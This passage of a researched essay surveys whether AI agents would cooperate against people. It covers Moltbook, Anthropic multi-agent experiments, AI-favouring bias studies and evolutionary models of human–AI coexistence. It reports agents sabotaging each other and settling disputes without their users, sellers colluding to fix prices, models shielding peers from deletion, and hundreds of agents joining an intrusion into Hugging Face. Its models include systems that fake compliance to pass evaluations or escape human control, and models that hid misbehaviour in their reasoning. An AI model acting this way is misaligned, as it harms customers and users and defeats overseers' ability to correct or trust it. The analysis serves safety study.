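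Agents also often mentioned their owners. The phrase "my human" appeared in about 9.4 per cent of the messages Holtz collected, and he suggests that it emerged as a cultural norm. Moltbook's instructions to every agent included the prompt "share something you helped your human with today", so although the phrase could suggest affection or a friendly society in the making, it may be no better evidence of the agents' attitude to people than the manifestos are.

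### One checklist for every agent

The site's instructions also shaped the agents' behaviour more broadly. After the change in February, each agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server every half hour and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that behaviour often changed when the instructions did. New limits on newcomers cut their first-day activity by 88 per cent. Around 1 March, Moltbook redesigned the checklist, instructing agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent. Until then, the checklist had no step for answering replies to one's own posts, which helps to explain why so few agents answered them.

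The shallow conversation on Moltbook is therefore a poor guide to how agents would behave with better memories, a shared task or instructions to keep talking. Only 1.5 per cent of agents named their model in their profiles, so researchers mostly don't know which model wrote which post and can't use the forum to compare how different models resist a hostile idea. Agents could also declare humanity obsolete without consequences, and none of these studies followed an agent from a manifesto to an attempt to harm anyone.

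Many agents could also act against people without first persuading one another, because anyone who controlled the checklist file could send the same instruction to every agent that followed it. Some of those agents had access to their owners' accounts. Attackers could try something similar through ordinary posts. According to Li, researchers at Simula Research Laboratory found instructions designed to hijack agents in 2.6 per cent of the forum's content. Differences in personality or values would protect people from such an attack only if those differences made some agents refuse.

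## Experiments on whether AI agents side with each other

To unite against humans, AI agents would have to treat one another as allies. Moltbook offers little evidence on whether they do, because its agents rarely replied to each other and had nothing to gain or lose from what they wrote. Researchers have run experiments in which agents can help, cheat or obstruct other agents, and a few that compare how models treat AI systems with how they treat people.

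### Copies of one model with conflicting orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model received conflicting orders. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. The program was on a machine that all three could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

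Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's with increasing aggression. No agent had started out hostile. Each was following its instructions, but this looked like an attack to the other two.

The researchers sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent shut the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
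- Truce: all three agreed on a way to stop.
- Stalemate: the conflict was still unsettled when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, about 118 of 120 episodes (98 per cent) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or in stalemate.

The 98 per cent figure describes only how the episodes ended. Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview often shut out their rivals before reversing this and making peace. If agents fought over something harder to restore than a computer program, such a truce could come too late to undo the damage.

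Sonnet 4.6 is also the model that ran the peaceful town in Emergence World. The town's residents had different roles, but none had orders that required defeating another resident. The town's peacefulness therefore depended on the situation as well as the model. Copies of one model presumably share the values their weights give them, yet conflicting instructions were enough to make them fight.

This is some evidence that identical systems would not automatically unite. Companies with rival interests will give their agents conflicting orders, even if all the agents run on the same weights. But the agents stay divided only until they find a deal, which Mythos 5 agents almost always did.

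The agents made some of these deals without involving people. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. A contest was a reasonable way to settle the conflict, since at least two of the three users had to be disappointed, but the users didn't choose it. In many other truces, agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

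A LessWrong post about the study, also called *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the question of whether Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If it did, developers might also be able to train agents to consult people before settling a dispute. If the ability to cooperate instead came with greater general competence, future agents may get better at making deals whether or not anyone wants them to.

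Agents also have to be good at working together to carry out a joint plan, and most current models aren't. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents wrote a lot of conflicting code and then abandoned it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by not editing each other's files. Only agents using the newer Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of their changes into the final program. Poor teamwork may protect people from an AI plot for now, but the differences between these models suggest that this protection won't last long.

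### Sellers that stopped competing

In another Anthropic experiment, agents cooperated without needing loyalty to each other. Three to eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand game, which economists use to study price competition. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

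A small example, with invented numbers, shows why self-interest is enough. Suppose four sellers buy at 10 and sell at 14, and 100 customers per round choose the cheapest seller or divide equally if prices match. Each seller then earns

25 × 4 = 100

per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all the customers and earns 399 in that round. But if the others respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing more. After four rounds, a seller that kept the price at 14 has earned 400, slightly more than the one that cut it. So if the sellers expect to meet for at least four rounds, each does better by keeping prices high.

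The sellers can collude without talking, as long as they meet repeatedly and can see one another's prices, which the public list showed them. Drexler includes both among the conditions that make collusion easier.

In a real market, this arrangement would cost customers money, even if the agents didn't dislike the customers or like each other. Each agent would be doing what its owner had asked, and the owners might be pleased with the profits. Each agent would also pass a check for hostility to humans, although together they would be harming everyone who bought from them.

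### Agents that all make the same choice

However, similar agents do not always cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, but all do worse if everyone betrays than if everyone cooperates. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. An agent that realised the others would choose as it did would have done better to cooperate.

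The agents also made similar choices when strategy was not involved. In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the project the same name. In another test, the researchers asked agents to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents working on similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. The researchers expect more variety outside the laboratory, because agents there will have different histories and run on different models.

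Agents that all make the same choice can cause damage if they share a limited resource. In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a computer system that could handle only a few at a time. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. It would also have failed any people relying on it, though no agent was trying to keep anyone out. A shared forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent such a failure, but the agents that fixed prices had also used communication to agree on rules.

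### Trusting a liar and ignoring a witness

A hostile minority of agents could trick agents that have no wish to harm people into helping it. To test how easily an agent can be deceived, Anthropic gave one a series of ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of several routes to take. The agent had to rely on reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that any source might be unreliable.

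As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models generally did better. The weaker models believed the liar because they had no habit of checking, not because they were taking its side against anyone. An agent could help a hostile minority in the same way, without knowing what the minority wanted.

People would also need agents to listen to a truthful witness. In a second test, groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also knew facts that should have changed the result. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups of other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

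Most of these groups therefore had the information they needed and still made the wrong choice. If one member of an AI society knew that a popular plan would hurt people, it might not mention this or might not convince the rest. This makes it less likely that one honest agent in a large group would be enough to protect humans.

Anthropic warns that simply making agents more sceptical would help them deal with liars but make them less willing to listen to a lone witness. The trade-off can't be strict, since Mythos 5 did best on both tests. But these are laboratory tasks whose answers the agents can work out from the reports, and a skilled liar would contradict honest sources less openly.

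### A preference for text written by AI

AI systems could also disadvantage people by favouring one another's work. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI bias* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) by giving models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a language model. They asked the models which item to recommend, without revealing who had written each description. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films.

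Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote descriptions and made choices. Thirteen research assistants also made choices, with six working on each type of item. They saw only the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Author of the AI text | Humans chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
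| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models and humans was very wide for products, at 53 percentage points with GPT-4's descriptions. It was much smaller for papers, and it disappeared for films when the text came from GPT-3.5.

These figures may understate the models' preference. Some models tended to choose whichever text came first, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. Suppose a model simply takes the first text 80 per cent of the time and in the remaining cases picks the AI text nine times out of ten. Its overall rate is

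0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58,

or 58 per cent, although it strongly prefers AI text whenever it pays attention to the content.

### Whether better writing explains the preference

The models might have preferred the AI-written descriptions because they were better. To test this, Laurito and colleagues had people judge the descriptions too. If AI text is better in ways that people can recognise, people should choose it about as often as models do, so the researchers count only the difference between the two rates as bias.

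Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models may be reacting to a familiar style rather than recognizing a fellow AI, and that human texts by amateurs may be less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that professionals often write product descriptions and that academics put great effort into their abstracts. They accepted that style may be the cause, but argued that a model still makes a mistake if it treats the style of a description as evidence about the product.

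Better writing probably doesn't explain the product results, because the human judges preferred the human-written descriptions, unless those judges were very unusual. The results for papers and films are less certain. With only six judges, a gap of 11 to 17 points is weak evidence, and research assistants may miss qualities in a scientific abstract that a specialist would value. The film summaries also differed in more than style. The models wrote theirs from only the title and year, so they may have mentioned different parts of the plot.

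Even if the preference is a bias, it is a bias toward the text rather than its author, so a person who asks a model to write an advertisement gets the same advantage as an AI seller would. Laurito and colleagues expect this to work like a tax on people, who would have to pay for a good model to get past other people's AI assistants. They also consider a more distant possibility that AI-run businesses keep the best models to themselves and come to trade mainly with each other. People would then lose business through many separate choices, without any agreement among AI systems to exclude them.

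### Whether models prefer their own text

If each model favoured its own writing, AI systems would be divided by model, and the bias against humans might be only a side effect of vanity. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same experiment to find out. Every model had judged the texts of every model, so Żatuchin could compare

premium = (average rate for a model's own texts) − (average rate for other models' texts).

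A model that writes well or is especially fond of AI text raises both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the difference.

For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8 per cent of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three types of item, the premium for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning which model's text counted as each model's own, and 17 of them produced a premium at least as large. Chance could easily explain the result, though a real premium of up to about four points remains possible.

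Żatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for AI-written text. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but he used published data that others can check. The result comes from five models that are now old and concerns short descriptions, so models may behave differently elsewhere. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026), *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening job applicants may systematically prefer résumés written by the same model. Of the other studies Żatuchin reviews, one tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Several found that models favoured related models by 3 to 12 points.

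These biases can also change between model generations. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that a bias for or against algorithms can reverse within a year. GPT-4's preferences are therefore weak evidence of whose work future models will favour.

### Dividing points between groups

The models in Laurito's experiment weren't told which texts people had written. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) told agents whether they were dealing with humans. They adapted a psychology experiment used to show that people favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless.

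The researchers put 64 agents into two groups. In each trial, one agent divided points between two others by choosing from 13 options. These ranged from the split that most favoured the first recipient to the split that most favoured the second, so a fair agent would choose near the middle. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, agents gave more to that recipient, even though both groups were made up entirely of AI agents.

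When the researchers then told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, choices moved back towards the middle and the remaining favouritism was no longer statistically significant. In this game, agents treated humans from another group better than AI agents from another group. We would expect the opposite if AI systems felt a general loyalty to each other.

Wang and colleagues think that models learn favouritism from human writing and also learn a separate rule about treating humans fairly. They found that the favouritism could persist when an agent was unsure whether it was dealing with a human. This is a serious weakness because agents often can't tell whether a person sent an email. The points in the experiment were also worth nothing, so it can't show whether agents would remain fair to humans if fairness meant giving up something of value.

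### Concern for other AI systems

Some models appear to care about other models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven situations where they could help or harm another AI system. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern. For example, it was the most likely to support an agent working under it that expressed distress. Both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models of their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 also helped more readily when helping required less sacrifice.

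The researchers say they measured only behaviour that looks like concern, because they can't easily tell what caused it. They add that concern for other AI systems might make agents better colleagues, but might also make them more willing to help a harmful agent.

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found in April 2026 that models sometimes acted to protect other models from deletion without being told to. A critic quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* suggests that the models may be imitating the protective behaviour in human writing. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, tested whether models are especially loyal to other AIs by comparing how they protected an AI agent facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal. It found no significant difference, which suggests a general reluctance to see a colleague removed.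 That reluctance could still be dangerous, because a model that monitors another model is useful only if it reports failures that might lead to a shutdown.

Agents can also make sacrifices for a group. *AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the others. Such behaviour makes a group more effective, whatever its goal.

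In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents' main motive was interest in how a test was scored. If METR is right, hundreds of agents acted together against people's interests without sharing any hostility towards them. Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents' concern for one another played any part.

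About 500 agents did not join. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no current evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Some of the 500 may not have known what was happening, so their silence doesn't prove they were indifferent. But the incident doesn't support Altman's hope that well-behaved AI systems would restrain the bad ones.

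## A model of natural selection: when dependence on humans favours helping them

The experiments described so far followed agents for hours or weeks. Over many years, the character of an AI society will also depend on which systems people and companies copy and which they abandon. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this selection will favour systems with little regard for people. He thinks diversity offers no protection, because it only widens the range of systems subject to selection.

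### How competition could favour selfish systems

Natural selection does not require genes. It needs a population whose members differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet these conditions, and his argument runs:

1. AI systems differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing systems, reuse training data and imitate rivals.
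3. Some kinds of system spread faster than others.
4. So natural selection acts on AI systems, and competition may let it shape them more than their designers' intentions do.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
6. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Here, "selfish" describes effects, not motives. A male lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more descendants, because their mother is soon ready to mate again. An AI system is selfish in the same sense if its behaviour helps systems like it to spread at the expense of others.

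For example, one company might tell its agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous company only tells its agents not to get caught. An agent with the looser instruction can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also profit from breaking the law. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. One developer building considerate systems therefore doesn't solve the problem, because less considerate systems can take over its market.

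Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. If competition rewards harmful traits such as selfishness, a varied AI society would acquire them sooner than a uniform one, and they could spread to all its members without any agreement among them.

The claim that selection favours selfishness is the easiest to dispute, because selection favours whatever helps a system spread. Farmers have bred sheep for thousands of years, which has made sheep more useful to people. People now choose which AI systems to buy, so usefulness helps those systems spread too. Hendrycks accepts this, but he points out that appearing useful could work as well as being useful. He also expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, eventually including the design of new ones, and people would then no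 longer choose which traits spread.

Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent competition. Even a national law might change which systems spread, if it barred dishonest agents from the market and inspectors could recognise them.

He allows that AI systems may at first gain from including people in their decisions, since varied groups often judge better than uniform ones. He expects this benefit to end once machines surpass people in every kind of thinking, and compares a mixed group at that point to a jury of adults and toddlers. But people also repair machines, and a system that breaks down needs someone to restart it, however clever it is.

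### Lineages, failures and repairs

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Lo and Zhao (2026) of the MIT Sloan School of Management, presents a model of evolution built around those repairs. Lo and Zhao start from Butler's conjecture that machines will treat people kindly because the machines depend on them, and ask when natural selection would make it true.

The model tracks lineages, which are groups of AI instances that inherit the same policy, such as the copies of one model family. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. In each generation, an instance either does something useful for people, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned" behaviour, or uses all its resources to produce more instances like itself, which they call "self-directed" behaviour.

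From time to time a shared failure strikes, such as a fault in the weights or a loss of power. An instance then survives only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself. The model uses these symbols:

- f is the share of a lineage's instances that help people. New generations inherit it.
- c is the share of its resources that an instance gives up by helping.
- p is the chance of a shared failure in any generation.
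- s is the targeting accuracy. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is how much helping improves an instance's chance of restoration.
- hH is the number of instances that a human restoration adds to the next generation.
- hA is the number that the lineage can carry over by restoring itself.
- m is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance produces in a normal generation.

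If people restore instances at random, s is 0.5 and r is 0. If they never make a mistake, both are 1. The average number of instances that each one leaves to the next generation is then:

| | Normal generation | Generation with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | m(1 − c) | s·hH + hA |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s)·hH + hA |

### Why shared benefits are not enough

Suppose that one lineage keeps the electricity grid running, and people use the reliable power to build more data centres. Every lineage can use them, including those that did nothing for the grid. In an invented example, the data centres raise every lineage's growth factor by 10 per cent, and helping lowers the helpful lineage's by 5 per cent. The helpful lineage then grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 per generation, and rivals that don't help grow by 1.10. Both grow faster than they would without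 the help, but the helpful lineage keeps shrinking relative to its rivals. Lo and Zhao calculate that after 50 generations, a lineage with this 5 per cent reduction and no special treatment has fallen to about 8 per cent of its former size relative to a self-directed rival.

In the model, this is the case where s = 0.5. Helpful and self-directed instances then have the same chance of restoration, so they differ only in the cost c, and selection favours giving no help. This holds however much the machines depend on people. Butler's conjecture does not account for the possibility that people will maintain kind and unkind machines alike, in which case a machine gains nothing by being kind.

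### Helping as insurance

Targeted restoration can change the result because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single disastrous generation can cancel the gains of many good ones. A lineage's long-run growth rate is

G(f) = (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)] + p log[f·s·hH + (1 − f)(1 − s)·hH + hA].

In the simplest case, people never restore the wrong instance and no lineage can restore itself, so only the helpful share f survives a failure. The table compares the sizes of four lineages after 98 normal generations and two failures, with c = 0.05 and each restored instance carrying over as one. A size of 1 is what a lineage would reach without helping or failing.

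| Share that helps | Size before any failure | Size after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.022 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The lineage that never helps is the largest until the first failure wipes it out. The lineage that always helps loses nothing in a failure, but helping slows its growth so much in normal times that it ends up smaller than the lineage that helps 40 per cent of the time. In this case the slope of G is p/f − (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which is zero at f = p/c. With two failures per hundred generations, f is 0.02/0.05, or 40 per cent.

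No instance has to understand any of this. Lineages with other shares simply leave fewer copies in the long run.

If people help only after failures and s is above 0.5, the favoured share is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. The next term subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get when people restore them by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

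### From 40 per cent to nothing

A failure probability of p = 0.02 means one total breakdown every 12 to 50 years, depending on the length of a generation. With c = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Targeting accuracy s | Self-restoration hA/hH | Calculation | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.400 − 0.1225 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.400 − 0.1225 − 0.245 | 3% |
| 0.9 | above about 0.23 | negative | 0% |

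A fairly small amount of independence therefore removes the incentive to help. When targeting is 90 per cent accurate, a lineage stops gaining from helpfulness once its own capacity for restoration is about a quarter of what people provide. Perfect targeting raises this limit only to about 41 per cent. If accuracy falls below about 78 per cent, selection favours giving no help, even in lineages that can't restore themselves.

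Selection also reduces the diversity it works on. Lo and Zhao simulated six lineages that began with equal numbers and helpful shares ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. At the values of p and c they used, selection favoured a share of 50 per cent, and the lineage with that share became the most common. An AI society could therefore start with many policies and end with one. But variety at the start could also benefit people, which Hendrycks plays down. Selection can only spread policies that already exist, so if every lineage is entirely self-directed, even perfect targeting cannot make helpful policies spread.

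### Paying for help in normal times

People don't have to wait for a failure to reward a helpful system. Lo and Zhao write B for a reward in normal times, as a fraction of m, and assume that people target it with the same accuracy s. Selection then favours lineages whose instances always help if

rB ≥ c.

With s = 0.9 and c = 0.05, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough. The condition contains neither p nor hA, so it can hold even if failures never occur and the machines can repair themselves. This makes regular rewards a much more reliable basis for cooperation than rescue after a disaster, provided that people still have something to give that helps the machines multiply, which is an economic question.

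Rewards will favour helpfulness to people in general only if those who give them care about people in general. In practice, companies would reward whatever benefited them. A company whose agents fixed prices, as the sellers in Anthropic's experiment did, might gladly pay to run more of them and restore them after a breakdown. Lo and Zhao, however, treat human responses as if they all served one interest.

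### Systems that learn to do without people

The favoured share shrinks as hA/hH rises, which can happen in two ways in the model. The first is that a lineage can spend some of its resources on repairing itself. In the example with 90 per cent accuracy, each unit of resources spent on helping people adds r/c = 16 times hH in restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair adds more than that, selection favours lineages that stop helping and repair themselves instead. The change is abrupt because helping and self-repair both provide restoration, so selection favours only the one that provides more per unit. This resembles the experiment with gut bacteria, in which one strain began to make its own amino acid and its partner died out.

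The other way needs no new technology. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of restoration, a larger AI population leaves less for each instance, so hH falls. A lineage with even a modest capacity to restore itself may keep growing until human help hardly matters. But some repairs aren't divided among instances, since engineers who fix a fault in shared weights fix it for all the copies at once.

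Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, described the same shift from dependence to independence without equations. They observed that computer viruses already had many features of living things but still relied on humans to create them and help them evolve. They expected a period of symbiosis in which people would redesign machines to benefit both, as engineers improve cars by changing the blueprints. Economic pressure would then produce more intelligent machines, which could eventually redesign themselves and might compete with people.

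Farmer and Belin wanted people to shape these machines early, and feared self-reproducing weapons above all, because it might be impossible to dismantle them later. But they didn't think human replacement would necessarily be a tragedy. They thought artificial successors might be wiser than people and the most beautiful thing humanity ever made. Someone could accept all of Lo and Zhao's mathematics and still disagree with them about which outcomes to avoid.

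### Who pays for the checking

Accurate targeting takes work, because somebody has to find out what each system has been doing. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people do this work and others restore systems at random. If everyone enjoys the resulting benefits equally, those who skip the work do better. The practice of checking then dies out, and AI systems lose their incentive to help.

In the worked example, if careful people restore the right instances 90 per cent of the time and everyone else chooses at random, overall accuracy reaches the necessary 78 per cent only when about 69 per cent of people are careful. Careful people may also keep part of the benefit for themselves, perhaps by getting better service. Checking can then spread, but only if enough people already do it. With fewer, there is too little helpful behaviour to make checking worth the effort, and the habit still dies out.

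This part of the model is less convincing than the formula for AI lineages. It treats carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads through differences in population growth, which would take many human generations. But people can change their habits within a year, and a government could tax everyone to fund inspectors, as many do for food safety. Lo and Zhao acknowledge leaving out such institutions. The free-rider problem remains, though, since voters and rival governments can also hope that someone else will pay.

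### How much help people need

A lineage's favoured share is the one that maximises its own growth, so it may be too small to keep people alive. In the model, the human population grows at the rate

γH + Λ[f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋].

Here γH is the growth rate without AI, β₊ measures the good that helpful activity does and β₋ the harm that self-directed activity does. Λ measures how strongly AI affects people, and it increases as AI instances become more numerous relative to humans. If Λ can increase without limit, people need a helpful share above

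f_req = β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

If helpful activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, more than 50 per cent of activity must be helpful for people to benefit overall, so the 40 per cent from the best case above is too low. If helpful activity does twice as much good, the share must be more than a third, so 40 per cent would be enough but 28 per cent would not.

The consequences of a shortfall depend on whether AI systems can manage alone. If their population can grow faster than the human population without any human restoration, people eventually die out. If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population can restore fewer of them, so each failure destroys a larger share of the AI population. The harm to people then lessens and their numbers recover. Complete dependence can therefore save humanity from extinction even when AI systems aren't kind enough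 to let it prosper, though few would call this cycle of decline and recovery symbiosis.

Between these extremes, luck can decide the outcome. More people can restore more machines, which makes helping people more worthwhile and lets the human population grow. This process also runs in reverse. Lo and Zhao found that helpfulness passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions but different random failures. In one simulation where people did well, five early failures slowed the growth of AI long enough for helpfulness to catch up. In another, with only one early failure, the human population declined towards zero.

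### When punishment favours pretence

Besides choosing which systems to repair, people can currently refuse to deploy a system or cut off its computing power. Lo and Zhao examine such penalties in a separate model without shared failures or rewards, where four kinds of AI compete. A self-directed system ignores people's wishes, a compliant one helps people, a pretender passes the evaluation without helping, and an escaper copies itself to computers that people don't control.

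In the example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge compliant and self-directed systems 10 per cent of the time but never catch a pretender. The table gives each kind's growth as a fraction of what a self-directed system would achieve without penalties.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretender | Escaper | Winner |
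|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | pretender |

Compliance wins if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A harsher penalty hurts compliant systems that evaluators wrongly condemn more, while pretenders escape it altogether. Lo and Zhao point to a real parallel, in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning and the models learned to hide it.

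The result depends heavily on the assumption that pretence always works. By the same arithmetic, if evaluators caught one pretender in twenty, compliance would win at every penalty above about 12 per cent. If pretending took less effort than helping and always worked, no penalty would make compliance win. Better tests may therefore achieve more than harsher punishments, especially if they make pretending take more effort.

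In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) also warns against both too little control and too much. The paper describes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people get services such as prediction and automation while AI systems get energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. Its model tracks the material security, trust and social legitimacy of humans and AI agents, and scores their coexistence as

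J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC.

S stands for safety, U for mutual usefulness, R for the ability to reverse decisions, D for freedom to develop within limits, and C for conflict. The Greek letters are weights. In Chakraborty's simulations, a governed partnership scored highly and neither side dominated. Badly judged governance led to domination, a lasting relationship with little benefit, or stunted development.

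But Chakraborty builds governance into the equations as a stabilising force, so the simulations can't show that real governance would have that effect. Lo and Zhao find that the behaviour that sustains a partnership may not survive competition. If a government relaxed its controls and people went back to restoring machines at random, the helpful lineages would start losing to their competitors again.

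### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula for the favoured share assumes that instances of the same lineage choose independently, so that some help and others don't. Anthropic's experiments give reason to doubt this, because agents often settled on the same strategy or even the same name. Lo and Zhao therefore consider the opposite extreme, where all instances of a lineage make the same choice in each generation. The lineage can then no longer protect itself by having some members help and others not, so selection favours either complete helpfulness or none.

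In the worked example, if the lineages can't restore themselves, this correlation means their instances should always help when targeting accuracy is above about 92.5 per cent and never help when it is lower. At 90 per cent, the favoured share falls from 28 per cent to zero. A small difference in the quality of supervision could therefore determine whether an AI society is entirely friendly or entirely self-directed.

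The equation for human growth is even weaker. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink, without deriving these effects from wages, food or health. But populations can also shrink because people choose to have fewer children, and people could become more numerous while losing control over their lives. The exact equation doesn't affect the conclusion that some help may not be enough, but it does affect the required share, which nobody knows.

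Nobody knows p either. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures that eliminated every instance except those people restored. They tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, with no rewards and no self-restoration. The favoured share was above zero in 7.9 per cent of them and high enough for human survival in 2.4 per cent. Adding a normal-time reward of B = 0.20 raised the survival figure from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, but the comparison supports the view that steady rewards matter more than rescue.

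In three simulated cases, people first used penalties and rewards to make AI systems helpful and then stopped, although they still favoured helpful systems when restoring them after failures. The helpful share averaged at least 87 per cent during the next human generation, far above its long-run values of 20 to 48 per cent, and typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach those values. People could therefore live with helpful systems for centuries while selection slowly made them less common.

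Change could come much faster if AI systems redesigned themselves, as Farmer and Belin expected, or if many generations passed within minutes, which Hendrycks thinks possible. Unlike the lineages in Lo and Zhao's model, systems that could redesign themselves might also work out which behaviour people reward and adopt it deliberately, for as long as it benefited them. Developers could keep training systems to be helpful even where competition favours other behaviour, if they were willing to accept the disadvantage.

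## Trade and complementary abilities: would machines have a use for people

The steady rewards in Lo and Zhao's model work only while people have something that machines can use. Butler's argument relied on the machines' need for food and repairs, but economists have a more general one that would apply even if machines did every job better than people.

### Why a better worker still hires a worse one

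A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if it is worse at making everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. He hires a secretary anyway, because each hour he spent typing would take an hour away from making deals.

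A human doctor could stay in work for the same reason. Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power can produce either $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 worth of medicine. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using it as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. If the AI does the engineering and the human practices medicine, they produce $2,200 together.

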